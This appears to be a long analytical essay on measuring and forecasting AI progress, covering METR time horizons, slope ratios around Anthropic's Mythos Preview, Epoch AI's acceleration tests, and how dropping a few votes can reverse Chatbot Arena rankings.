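The argument for using only recent data is that labs now make models differently. Epoch AI found that AI progress sped up on several measures around the time in 2024 when labs introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Labs train these models with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets a reward for success. This works best when a computer can check the answer, as it can for METR's tasks. If this training explains the speed-up, horizons from 2019 to 2023 reflect an obsolete way of building AI.

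Even if progress really did speed up, the faster rate may not last. If the speedup came from labs raising their spending on reinforcement learning from a small base, the boost should weaken once that spending takes up a large share of the training budget.

The short record also relies on the weakest measurements. In the January 2026 task set, people had been timed completing only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR estimated how long the rest would take. METR's Tom Cunningham has pointed out that a systematic error in those estimates could lead METR to misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025.

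Random errors in task length probably matter too. The tasks that appear longest are disproportionately ones whose length someone overestimated, which inflates the measured horizons of models strong enough to solve them. In a note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for this could lower the horizons of the strongest models by around 30%, but could not rule out a reduction anywhere from 0 to 60%. The correction barely changed the 50% horizons of models released before Opus 4.5. An error that affects only the newest models changes the slope of a trend much more when the trend is fitted to a short period than to a long one.

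### Curves that match the past and then diverge

All these forecasts assume a constant doubling time, which the past data can't confirm. In a Bayesian reanalysis of METR's data, which estimated a range of plausible values for the trend, four growth curves fitted the past equally well but gave diverging forecasts.

METR defends the exponential because it fitted the models up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola (a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date). It rejects an S-shaped curve because nobody has seen growth slow down yet. The exponential seems a sensible default, but the lack of a visible slowdown is weak evidence about what happens next. If horizons were heading for a ceiling ten times today's level, an S-shaped (logistic) curve would now be only 10%, or 0.15 doublings, below the exponential. METR's uncertainty intervals are far too wide to reveal a difference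 that small.

Acceleration can be just as hard to see. Suppose the next doubling takes 131 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. The horizon then reaches a working month only slightly sooner, after 317 days instead of 344. But ten doublings take 853 days instead of 1,310, and by day 1,310 the horizon is infinite. METR's note on limits gives an example from the timelines model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Changing the model's assumption about how quickly doublings speed up can move its forecast for the first AI able to automate coding from 2028 to 2050.

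### Doubts about the measure itself

Some critics think that people arguing over periods trust the horizon estimates too much. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the leading models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, a range covered by just 14 tasks in the original set. The topics of those tasks were public, so a lab could raise its score by training on similar work, perhaps unintentionally. One reply was that such noise hardly threatens the conclusion that progress is exponential. That is a fair defence of the long-run trend, but it does little to support a doubling time measured from 2024.

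Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, question whether multiplying the time horizon by the same factor always means the same gain in ability. They refitted the results of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks, using a curve that lets difficulty rise unevenly with the time a task takes humans. Among tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

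GPT-4 and GPT-4o had horizons of roughly 3 to 6 minutes, so a record that starts in 2023 or 2024 begins during this flat stretch. That probably doesn't explain away the recent speed-up. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability without converting it into human time. After rescaling, those abilities were almost identical to the horizons from a straight-line fit like METR's. They don't dispute the exponential growth either.

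The logistic formula can also lower a model's time horizon when its results improve. METR altered the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. This happened because the formula fits a single slope to the whole curve. A few failures on easy tasks make the curve shallower, and here a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length.

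Other reasonable curves lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 35%, though the results generally stayed within the published intervals. The horizons of older models mostly changed less, because the task set contains many tasks that are too hard for those models. The choice of curve therefore affects the recent slope more than the long-run one.

A broader complaint is that benchmark tasks are too tidy. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside AI companies show much shorter time horizons than METR's chart, and that the gap is growing. Part of the evidence comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which estimates that the success rate of OpenAI's agents on research tasks needing two to four hours of human work rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. On tasks needing four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

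METR's formula converts those percentages into rough horizons if we treat every task in a band as having the band's middle length (on a logarithmic scale). This gives about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 15 minutes in October. So Naam is right that the horizon is far below 27 hours. But it still doubled about every five months, which is faster than METR's long-run trend. If METR's 3.6-month doubling time and this five-month one both continued, the ratio between the two horizons would roughly double every year, as Naam's argument implies. The five-month figure deserves little trust, though, because it comes from only two dates.

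METR has never claimed that its horizons apply to all work. For example, it found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight. METR also tested judgement in its November update, and its staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful, Newsroom America reported.

### How the forecasts have done

Neither of the March 2025 forecasts had done well by November 2026. A seven-month doubling time, counted from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release in February 2025, implied a horizon of about 8 hours by then, and a three-month doubling time implied about 120 hours. METR's figure of 27 hours is 1.8 doublings above the slow forecast and 2.2 below the fast one.

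We can test the January 2026 rates the same way, starting from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes. The Mythos Preview result of roughly 16 hours comes from Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. The forecast for Mythos Preview uses the date METR published the measurement.

| Doubling time | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, May 2026 | Best public models, November 2026 |
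|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days (since 2019) | 6.9 hours | 9.5 hours | 19 hours |
| 131 days (since 2023) | 7.9 hours | 12.8 hours | 36 hours |
| 89 days (since 2024) | 9.4 hours | 19.4 hours | 90 hours |
| METR's estimate | about 12 hours | about 16 hours | up to 27 hours, on newer tasks |

In May the fastest rate looked best. By November it had overshot by 1.7 doublings, while the rate since 2023 had never missed by more than 0.6. This is only weak evidence for using the period since 2023, because the November tasks were harder and may give models lower horizons than the old tasks would have. Starting from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, even METR's own new rate of one doubling every 3.6 months would have given 52 hours by November instead of 27.

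The February result also does little to show which of the three forecasts is right. METR first estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at 14.5 hours, then at about 12 after correcting a fitting error. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gave the interval as 5 to 66 hours, which includes all three forecasts. The upper limit is 3.7 doublings above the lower one, or two years of progress at the long-run rate.

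The choice of tasks matters as much. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, Opus 4.6's horizon dropped to 7 hours 11 minutes, because the model had done very well on a handful of public research problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on those problems. Opus 4.6's horizon was longer than even the fastest forecast predicted when measured on all the tasks, but close to the slowest forecast when measured on only the private ones.

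More time would help tell the forecasts apart, since the fastest and slowest diverge by about 2.3 doublings a year. If they start from the same point, the gap between them takes nearly seven months to match the distance from Opus 4.6's estimate to its lower limit, and about 13 months to match the distance to its upper limit. Repeating the same tasks would help much less, because extra runs add little information. Nguyen and Fithian found that a model either passed every run of a task or failed every run 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. METR regards the limited selection of tasks as its main source of uncertainty.

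Some forecasters still reacted strongly to Opus 4.6. Akimov, in *AGI Progress Journal*, compared it with GPT-5.2, which is dated 56 days earlier in METR's record, and calculated a doubling time of 49 days. Akimov used an accelerating curve to forecast a horizon of more than 60 hours by July 2026. In November, METR's best public figure was still less than half that.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, describes a more cautious forecast, made in January 2026 for the end of that year. The long-run trend implied a time horizon of slightly less than 20 hours. Cotra raised the median to 24 hours in case the faster recent trend was real, with a 20th to 80th percentile range of 15 to 40. Then Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. Cotra concluded that agents were unlikely to still be failing half the time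 at 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. On METR's newer and harder tasks, the best public models of November had a horizon of up to 27 hours, close to the 24-hour median that Cotra had abandoned.

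## Whether AI progress has sped up: breakpoints and the newest models

METR's shorter doubling times for recent years suggest that AI progress has sped up. The usual measure of a speed-up is the slope ratio, the rate of progress after a chosen date divided by the rate before it. An analyst calculates it in four steps:

1. List the frontier models, meaning those that scored higher than every earlier model, in order of date.
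2. Choose a breakpoint, the date at which the trend may change slope.
3. Fit one straight line to the models before the breakpoint and another to the models after it.
4. Divide the second slope by the first.

A ratio of 1 means no change, and 2 means progress is now twice as fast. The late line is usually fitted to only a few points, so the last one can change its slope a lot.

The eight-model example shows how much this matters. Ability rose by one doubling a quarter until the last model, which came in one doubling above the line. If the late part holds only the last two models, its slope is 2 and so is the ratio. With three models in the late part the ratio is 1.5, and with four it is 1.3, although nothing has changed except the breakpoint. In general, when the late part holds $k$ models and the last one lies $d$ above the old line, the ratio is

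$$1+\frac{6d}{k(k+1)}$$

These three ratios are about equally strong evidence of a speed-up, even though the ratio from two models is 2 and the ratio from four is only 1.3. Suppose again that models normally scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of half a doubling. Scatter alone then gives the late slope a standard deviation of 0.71 with two models, 0.35 with three and 0.22 with four. If we treat the early slope as exact, each ratio is about 1.3 to 1.4 standard deviations above 1, and chance would produce a result that high about one time in twelve.

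### The bend at Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview introduced the slope ratio to track the company's own progress. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that compresses two years of progress into one, which corresponds to a ratio of 2. When Anthropic placed the breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview in turn, the ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3.

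Nearly all of that range comes from the late slope. With the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5, the slope in Anthropic's chart is 15.5 index points a year before it and 28.8 after. With the breakpoint at Opus 4.6, the early slope is almost the same, at 15.7, but the late slope is 67.4. Opus 4.6 came out only two months before Mythos Preview, so the higher ratio essentially reflects that one model's score.

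Anthropic tested how fragile the result was by removing families of benchmarks and cohorts of models. It also refitted the whole index as of each past release date, using only the data available then. This walk-forward check tests whether every new model looked like a break in the trend on the day it came out. If so, one more apparent break would mean little.

The card gives no figures for these checks. Anthropic wrote in one place that the removals confirmed that the ratio was relatively stable, but in another that the size of the bend varied significantly with the changes. Both could be true if the bend always appeared but was not always the same size. Anthropic worried most about the choice of benchmarks, because most of them were too easy for Mythos Preview and a different reasonable selection could have made its lead look larger or smaller.

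Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, mainly because staff who used the model every day found it nowhere near able to replace senior researchers. The ratio was not the deciding factor. Through interviews, Anthropic also traced the gains to human research. It called the interviews its most direct evidence about what caused the bend, but also the evidence it could least substantiate publicly.

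### What the frontier rule leaves out

Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after Mythos Preview. The Opus 4.7 system card put the new model about 1.0 point above the trend fitted to the eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6, and Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above it. That trend rises 13.6 points a year, so Opus 4.7 was about four weeks ahead of it and Mythos Preview about five months ahead.

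Opus 4.7 did not change the slope ratio, because it scored below Mythos Preview and so was not a frontier model. This is a limitation of the ratio, since an ordinary result right after a surprising one should make the surprise seem more likely to be a one-off.

The same thing can happen in the eight-model example. Suppose a ninth model is released in quarter 8 and scores 8, exactly on the old line. The frontier rule leaves it out because it only equals the previous model's score. The table shows the effect of including it.

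| First quarter of the late part | Ratio under the frontier rule | Ratio with the ninth model included |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 1.1 |

One ordinary model would nearly erase the speed-up if it were counted, but the rule excludes it from the frontier. This only delays the correction. If the next model is also on the old trend line, it scores 9 and joins the frontier, and the ratio in the first row falls from 2 to 0.93.

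The rule is still defensible, because people who worry about acceleration mostly care about the most capable models, and without some such rule a lab that released several small, cheap models would appear to be slowing down. Anthropic also applies it to every model, regardless of how that changes the result. The rule favours lucky scores, since a model that scores too high sets a record and one that scores too low drops out, but this happens on both sides of the breakpoint, so it partly cancels in the ratio. It makes sense to keep the rule and also show the models it excludes, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.7.

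Opus 4.7 is weak evidence against a lasting speed-up because it was announced only nine days after Mythos Preview, which left little time to use Mythos Preview in building it.

### The speed-up of 2024

An earlier speed-up, in 2024, has been tested much better. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* put a breakpoint in April 2024 and found that the top ECI score rose 90% faster after it. METR's time horizons grew 40% faster after a breakpoint in October 2024. The six-month gap between the breakpoints is unsurprising because breakpoint methods are bad at dating changes, but the two estimates differ enough to leave the size of the speed-up uncertain.

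In April 2026 Epoch AI published a study that did not depend on a single breakpoint. It used four measures of ability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizons, an index built from mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of machine-learning problems that models solve by writing code. For each measure it compared eight curves:

- a single straight line;
- a line that could bend once;
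- separate lines for reasoning models and for all others;
- five curves that steepen over time, the gentlest barely faster than a straight line and the most extreme a hyperbola.

More flexible curves nearly always fit past data better, so Epoch AI judged the curves by walk-forward tests with a growing window. Before comparing them, it chose average error over the six months after each window as its main measure.

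Epoch AI then checked whether the winning curve depended on a few observations. It dropped each observation in turn, or each continuous block of 10% of the data if it had converted them to daily values. Any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials joined the set of best performers. With 20 or fewer observations, beating the winner in one trial is enough, so it is hard for any one curve to win outright. Removing a block can also show the combined effect of neighbouring models.

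Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of a speed-up. A separate line for reasoning models fit these three best, starting with a one-off jump and then rising two to three times as fast as the line for other models. Several of the steepening curves also fit well, so Epoch AI could not determine the rate precisely. The overall conclusion held when Epoch AI replaced record-setting models with the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so it does not depend on using only record-setting models.

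The speed-up depends on including reasoning models. In figures from Epoch AI, the best non-reasoning model's score rose from 128.8 in May 2024 to 135.8 in February 2025, or about 9.5 points a year. With reasoning models included, the best score rose from the same starting point to 154 in November 2025, or about 16.6 points a year. Anyone forecasting the frontier would still include reasoning models.

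The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no speed-up; a single straight line fit it best. Epoch AI suggests that the benchmark's restrictions may explain this. Models get five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, and labs have not focused their reinforcement learning on those conditions. The other three measures consist largely of programming and mathematics, which suit this training much better. If so, the speed-up is real but covers a narrower range of abilities than the term "AI progress" implies.

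Another possible explanation is that WeirdML V2 has only about one year of results from before reasoning models, so a change in the trend could easily go undetected. The data can't separate the two explanations, so WeirdML V2 is a reason for caution about other kinds of work but not much of a reason to doubt the speed-up in programming and mathematics.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Epoch AI's study appeared days after Mythos Preview, too early to settle whether Anthropic had sped up again. METR later investigated this by examining internal data at Anthropic and holding about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The work ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave METR free use of its models.

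METR estimated that Anthropic's AECI scores had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, it thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. That caution seems right, because the 95% interval reflects only the uncertainty within METR's preferred method, and Bot Mutiny reported that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across alternative analysis methods.

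Anthropic's lower figure of 1.7, which leaves out the newest unreleased models, came from its system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, as Infobae noted.

A gap of 0.2 matters mainly because so much attention falls on the number 2. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below 2 and allowed that the true figure might exceed it. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is meaningless given an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but "not yet" made it sound like a finding. METR concluded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly already crossed the company's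 early warning threshold.

Readers can check very little of this because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and did so extensively. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and which findings depended on it. Much of the redacted evidence was also ambiguous, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduced a statement in which McCandlish argued that revealing what drove the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster. McCandlish also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis of its pace. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), some critics already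 doubted that METR could act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs.

METR saw the redacted evidence before reaching its conclusions, so the redactions did not bias its estimates the way selectively excluding data would. But Anthropic withheld information that could help rivals speed up, and there would have been less of it to withhold if METR had found no speed-up. Outsiders therefore see less of the evidence when the finding is more alarming.

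### A slow starting point

A slope ratio can be high because recent progress was fast or because earlier progress was slow. According to Infobae, METR cautioned that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low. If a normal rate for that period would have been 25% higher than the measured one, a ratio of 1.9 would fall to about 1.5.

The Mythos Preview card put the trend up to Opus 4.6 at 15.7 points a year, while the Opus 4.7 card put it at 13.6, perhaps because Anthropic had refitted the index or drawn the line differently. Any ratio calculated from this rate changes by about 15% depending on which figure is used.

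When METR included models from all developers, the ratio dropped from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggested two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would mean part of its speed-up isn't real, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist offers a third explanation, that labs sped up at different times. OpenAI accounted for most of the industry's 2024 speed-up, and Anthropic's models showed no speed-up then. Anthropic's rate of progress roughly doubled in late 2025, about a year after OpenAI's. Because each company's rate doubled only once, the industry frontier is not now moving at four times its original rate. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's speed-up came from the same large-scale training of reasoning models, which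 happened later there.

This fits the lower ratio for all developers, since a baseline that starts in March 2024 already contains most of OpenAI's speed-up. It may also explain why Mythos Preview was a leap compared with Anthropic's earlier models but roughly on trend for an industry that had already sped up. Benjamin Todd wrote that the model was on trend in one chart of capabilities, but that in Anthropic's chart it appeared to represent six months of progress in 2.2 months. A reader replied that both charts used the same Anthropic data, and that the first had only converted the scores to the public ECI scale to show them beside models from OpenAI and Google.

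nostalgebraist's account leaves Anthropic's speed-up intact but disputes its cause, which matters for forecasts. METR guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, while accepting that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If METR is right, better models could speed up progress further. If Anthropic was mainly catching up on a training method, there is less reason to expect another bend. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but that doesn't decide between the two accounts, and much of the evidence that might is in the redacted part.

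### One step or a faster trend

The public record is also consistent with Anthropic's rate of progress never having changed. Mythos Preview could have been a one-time jump, with later models improving from that higher level at the old rate. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi called this a valid claim for anyone looking only at released models, but said the unreleased models rule it out.

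A single jump can look like a faster trend. A jump of $J$ points halfway through a period of $L$ years adds $1.5J/L$ to the slope of a line fitted across the period, if the models are evenly spaced. Suppose Anthropic's models always improve by 15 points a year, apart from one jump of 6 points at Mythos Preview in April 2026. April is halfway through the year that began in October 2025, so the fitted slope for that year is 24 points a year. That is 1.6 times the underlying rate, which hasn't changed, and is close to the ratio of 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card.

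The unreleased models are a useful test of this reading because they extend the record past the supposed step. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent ones, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training finished between July and October 2026. If the step fully explained the result, adding these models should have lowered the ratio or left it about the same, but it rose from 1.7 to 1.9.

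The newest models are few and not equally informative. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in several ways and noticed that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 had the same dates as released models. The scores in each pair were only 1.6 to 1.7 points apart, or about three weeks of progress at the new rate, so much of the extra evidence probably comes from Model 4 and the final Model 3. dprkay also found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fit the data quite well, but a jump alone did not.

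METR's comparison of totals supports the same conclusion. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR's finding that Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years before. Two years at 15 points a year would total 30 points, while one year at that rate plus a 6-point jump would total only 21. Random error in the newest score is unlikely to account for the whole 9-point difference if the score's interval is similar to that of Mythos 5.1, whose lower limit was less than 4 points below the estimate.

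Inconsistent dating could explain some apparent speedups. Developers finish training a model before they release it, so if an analyst dates older models by release and the newest by the end of training, the latest progress appears to have taken less time. A two-month gap between the end of training and release would make fourteen months of ordinary progress look like twelve, or nearly 1.2 times as fast.

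The table sets out how the estimate for Anthropic changes with the models and the method.

| Models and method | Later growth relative to earlier growth |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate, including unreleased models | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| Haiku 5.5 system card, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 |
| dprkay's fit, with a separate jump at Mythos Preview | 1.63 |
| METR's estimate with all developers' models | 1.4 |
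| Range of METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |

Every figure is above 1, and nostalgebraist points out that Anthropic's late-2025 bend is visible in the ordinary ECI, without any internal models or benchmarks. So the claim that Anthropic has lately moved faster than its own earlier trend holds under all of these exclusions, though only barely at the bottom of METR's range, where a ratio of 1.1 from so few models would be hard to tell from no change. The exclusions do not support the stronger claim that its speed has doubled. The claim that it kept moving faster after Mythos Preview matters most for a forecast, but it depends on one or two models that nobody outside Anthropic can test.

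Results from later models will help more than further analysis of the existing ones. If Mythos Preview was a one-time jump and progress continues at the old rate, later models will dilute the jump's effect, and a line fitted from October 2025 to October 2027 would give a ratio of only about 1.2. If the trend has become faster, the ratio will stay near 1.9.

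## When dropping a handful of observations reverses a result

The evidence that Anthropic kept moving faster after Mythos Preview comes from one or two models, which an analyst can find by deleting the most recent data points. In a leaderboard built from tens of thousands of votes, it isn't obvious which votes to delete, but the analyst can still test the worst case by looking for the smallest set whose removal would reverse the conclusion.

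Suppose people compare answers from two AI models 1,000 times and prefer model A 540 times. If the models were equally good, A's lead would vary around zero with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1000}$, or about 32 votes. The actual lead of 80 votes is 2.5 standard deviations, more than the 1.96 needed for statistical significance at the 5% level.

Now delete $k$ of A's wins. The lead stays significant as long as

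$$\frac{80-k}{\sqrt{1000-k}} \ge 1.96$$

Deleting 19 of A's votes (1.9% of all votes) makes its lead over B statistically insignificant, because the z-statistic falls from 1.98 after 18 deletions to 1.95 after 19, below the 1.96 threshold. Deleting 80 produces a tie, and deleting 81 puts B ahead. B's lead becomes significant after 138 deletions.

Deleting votes at random reduces A's lead far less. A random 81 votes would typically include about 44 of A's wins and 37 of B's, so removing them would leave A ahead by about 73.

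### Approximating the worst set

The smallest set is easy to find here because all of A's wins are interchangeable. In most datasets, each observation has a different effect, and there are too many possible sets to check them all. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2021), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, point out that 400 observations contain over a billion sets of four. At one second per analysis, checking every set would take 33 years.

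Their approximation needs only the original analysis and a quick calculation for each observation:

1. Give each observation a weight $w_n$, which is 1 if the observation is in the data and 0 if it is not.
2. Calculate $\psi_n$, the derivative of the result with respect to each weight, with all the weights at 1. This measures how strongly the observation pulls on the result.
3. Sort the observations by $\psi_n$.
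4. Starting with those that do most to support the conclusion, add up the $\psi_n$ until the total is large enough to reverse it.
5. Delete those observations and repeat the original analysis to confirm the reversal.

The method treats the result $\phi$ as a straight-line function of the weights:

$$\phi(w) \approx \phi(1) + \sum_n (w_n - 1)\,\psi_n$$

Deleting a set of observations should therefore lower the result by roughly the sum of their $\psi_n$.

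In the voting example, the result is A's share of the votes, 0.54. The derivative is $(1-0.54)/1000 = 0.00046$ for each of A's wins and $-0.00054$ for each loss. Lowering the share by 0.04 should therefore require deleting 87 of A's wins. Without them, A loses by 453 to 460, which confirms the reversal.

However, the true minimum is 81. The approximation overshoots because it doesn't account for each deletion making the remaining votes count slightly more. Repeating the analysis proves that 87 deletions are enough, but it can't rule out a smaller number.

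### Why more data may not help

Broderick and colleagues found that fragility depends mainly on a signal-to-noise ratio. The signal, $\Delta$, is how far the result must move to change the conclusion. The noise, $\sigma$, measures how strongly individual observations typically pull on the result:

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_n (N\psi_n)^2}$$

According to the approximation, deleting a fraction $\alpha$ of the data can reverse the conclusion when

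$$\frac{\Delta}{\sigma} \le T_\alpha, \qquad T_\alpha = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{worst } \alpha N}\frac{N|\psi_n|}{\sigma}$$

$T_\alpha$ depends mostly on $\alpha$, the fraction of observations deleted, and cannot exceed $\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)}$. In the voting example, the signal is 0.04 and the noise is 0.498, so the signal-to-noise ratio is 0.08. $T_\alpha$ reaches 0.08 when $\alpha$ is about 8.7%, which again gives 87 deletions.

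The standard error, $\sigma/\sqrt N$, shrinks towards zero as $N$ grows, but neither side of the condition above shrinks with $N$. The table shows the consequence for three imaginary votes.

| Comparisons | A's wins | Lead in standard errors | Deletions that put B ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 540 | 2.5 | 81 (8.1%) |
| 100,000 | 54,000 | 25 | 8,001 (8.0%) |
| 1,000,000 | 505,000 | 10 | 10,001 (1.0%) |

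The result in the last row is much stronger than the one in the first by the usual standard, but reversing it would require deleting an eighth of the share of votes needed to reverse the first.

If an analyst fears that 20 votes are corrupt, collecting more data helps because those 20 become a smaller share of the sample. More data doesn't help in the same way if the fear is that 1% of users vote in an unusual way, because a larger sample also includes more of those users.

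As data accumulate, deleting a smaller share of them can overturn a finding of no difference. If two models tie 500–500, deleting 61 of one model's wins (6.1% of the comparisons) gives the other a significant lead. If they tie over a million comparisons, deleting 1,959 wins (0.2%) is enough.

Dropping a handful of observations can reverse a result even when the data are good and the model is correct. Broderick and colleagues simulated data that matched their regression model exactly and still found fragile results whenever the noise was large compared with the signal.

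### Examples from economics

Broderick and colleagues tested several well-known economics experiments. One covered Oregon's 2008 lottery for places in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. Another measured how Progresa, a Mexican programme that gave cash to poor households, affected those households and their better-off neighbours. The researchers also tested seven trials of microcredit (small loans to people who may lack access to banks).

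The table shows how many observations they removed to reverse the sign of an estimate.

| Estimate | Approximate sample | Distance from zero, in standard errors | Removed to reverse the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microcredit and business profit, Mexico | 16,600 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Microcredit and business profit, Mongolia | 960 | 1.5 | 16 (1.7%) |
| Cash transfers and neighbours' consumption | 3,800 | 2.3 | 21 (0.55%) |
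| Medicaid and days in good health | 21,900 | 2.3 | 73 (0.33%) |
| Medicaid and self-rated health | 23,400 | 5.1 | 275 (1.2%) |
| Cash transfers and poor households' consumption | 10,500 | 7.6 | 697 (6.6%) |

The Mexican microcredit result is less alarming than it sounds, because the estimate was so close to zero that nobody should have relied on its sign. The effect of removing 15 observations is more worrying, because the estimate changed from a loss of 4.55 dollars a fortnight to a statistically significant gain of 7.03. The standard error also fell from 5.88 to 2.55, so the new estimate looked much more precise than the original.

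Statistical significance was often easier to overturn than the sign of an effect. Removing 10 people made the Medicaid result for days in good health non-significant, and removing three households did the same to the result for neighbours' consumption. The consumption result was this fragile even though the original researchers had already excluded neighbours with extremely high consumption.

### Two votes on Chatbot Arena

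Chatbot Arena ranks AI models by showing users two answers to their question and asking which is better. Since models face different opponents, their raw win rates are not comparable. The site instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a method from 1952 that gives each competitor $i$ a score $\theta_i$ and assumes that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma(\theta_i - \theta_j)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function used earlier for time horizons, not the noise. A lead of 0.1 implies a 52.5% chance of winning. The fitted scores make the actual votes most probable. Only differences between scores affect these probabilities, so one model's score is fixed in advance. To handle ties, Chatbot Arena counts each win or loss as two matches with the same outcome, and each tie as one win and one loss.

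Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, applied Broderick and colleagues' method to the gap between two models' scores. They tested whether the top five could change, for example, by comparing models inside it with models outside it, starting with the closest pairs. They refitted the whole ranking after each deletion, which confirmed every reversal they report. Checking about 50,000 votes took less than three minutes on a laptop.

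They tested released datasets from Chatbot Arena and three related sites, which cover questions about images (Vision Arena), web development (Webdev Arena) and answers based on web searches (Search Arena). They also tested data from MT-bench, a fixed set of questions for AI models, and from two sports.

| Ranking | Who judged | Matches | Removed to change first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 57,477 | 2 (0.003%) |
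| NBA basketball | – | 109,892 | 17 (0.015%) |
| Chatbot Arena | AI model | 49,938 | 9 (0.018%) |
| Vision Arena | People | 29,845 | 28 (0.09%) |
| Webdev Arena | People | 10,501 | 18 (0.17%) |
| Search Arena | People | 24,469 | 61 (0.25%) |
| MT-bench | AI model | 2,400 | 40 (1.7%) |
| ATP tennis | – | 278 | 6 (2.2%) |
| MT-bench | People | 3,355 | 92 (2.7%) |

Lower places on Chatbot Arena were also easy to change. Removing three human votes changed the top five, and removing one changed the top ten. Neither human-judged nor AI-judged rankings were consistently more robust.

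The two models competing for first place were the 1106 and 0125 preview versions of GPT-4. Huang and colleagues give conflicting accounts of which ranked first, but the two deleted votes must have been losses by the runner-up, since deleting a loss helps the loser. The answers they reproduce are from 0125, so that was probably the runner-up.

In one vote, a user asked how to make Python classes that people can install with pip, and preferred an unfinished answer by Vicuna-13b to GPT-4's. In the other, a student asked for challenging C++ projects for a CV, and preferred StripedHyena-Nous-7B's list of mostly general AI projects to GPT-4's answer. Both winners ranked far below GPT-4. When the researchers showed the answers to GPT-5.1, it judged GPT-4's clearly better both times.

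Upsets like these have a large influence because a vote shifts a score roughly in proportion to how unexpected the result is. If GPT-4 had a 95% chance of winning, a loss shifts its score nearly twice as much as a loss to an equal opponent.

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the competitors' names and the outcome, so dropping any other loss by the same model to the same opponent would have had the same effect. The reversal therefore doesn't show that the two votes were bad. The top two were also almost tied. When Huang and colleagues deleted a random 1% of the human votes, Chatbot Arena's leader changed in 23 of 100 trials. On every other ranking in the table, the leader stayed the same in all 100.

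They also checked whether the ranking was fragile because the top two models were so close. After they removed all the runner-up's matches, it took 38 deleted votes to change the leader. After they removed the second- to fifth-placed models, it took 63, still only 0.1% of the votes.

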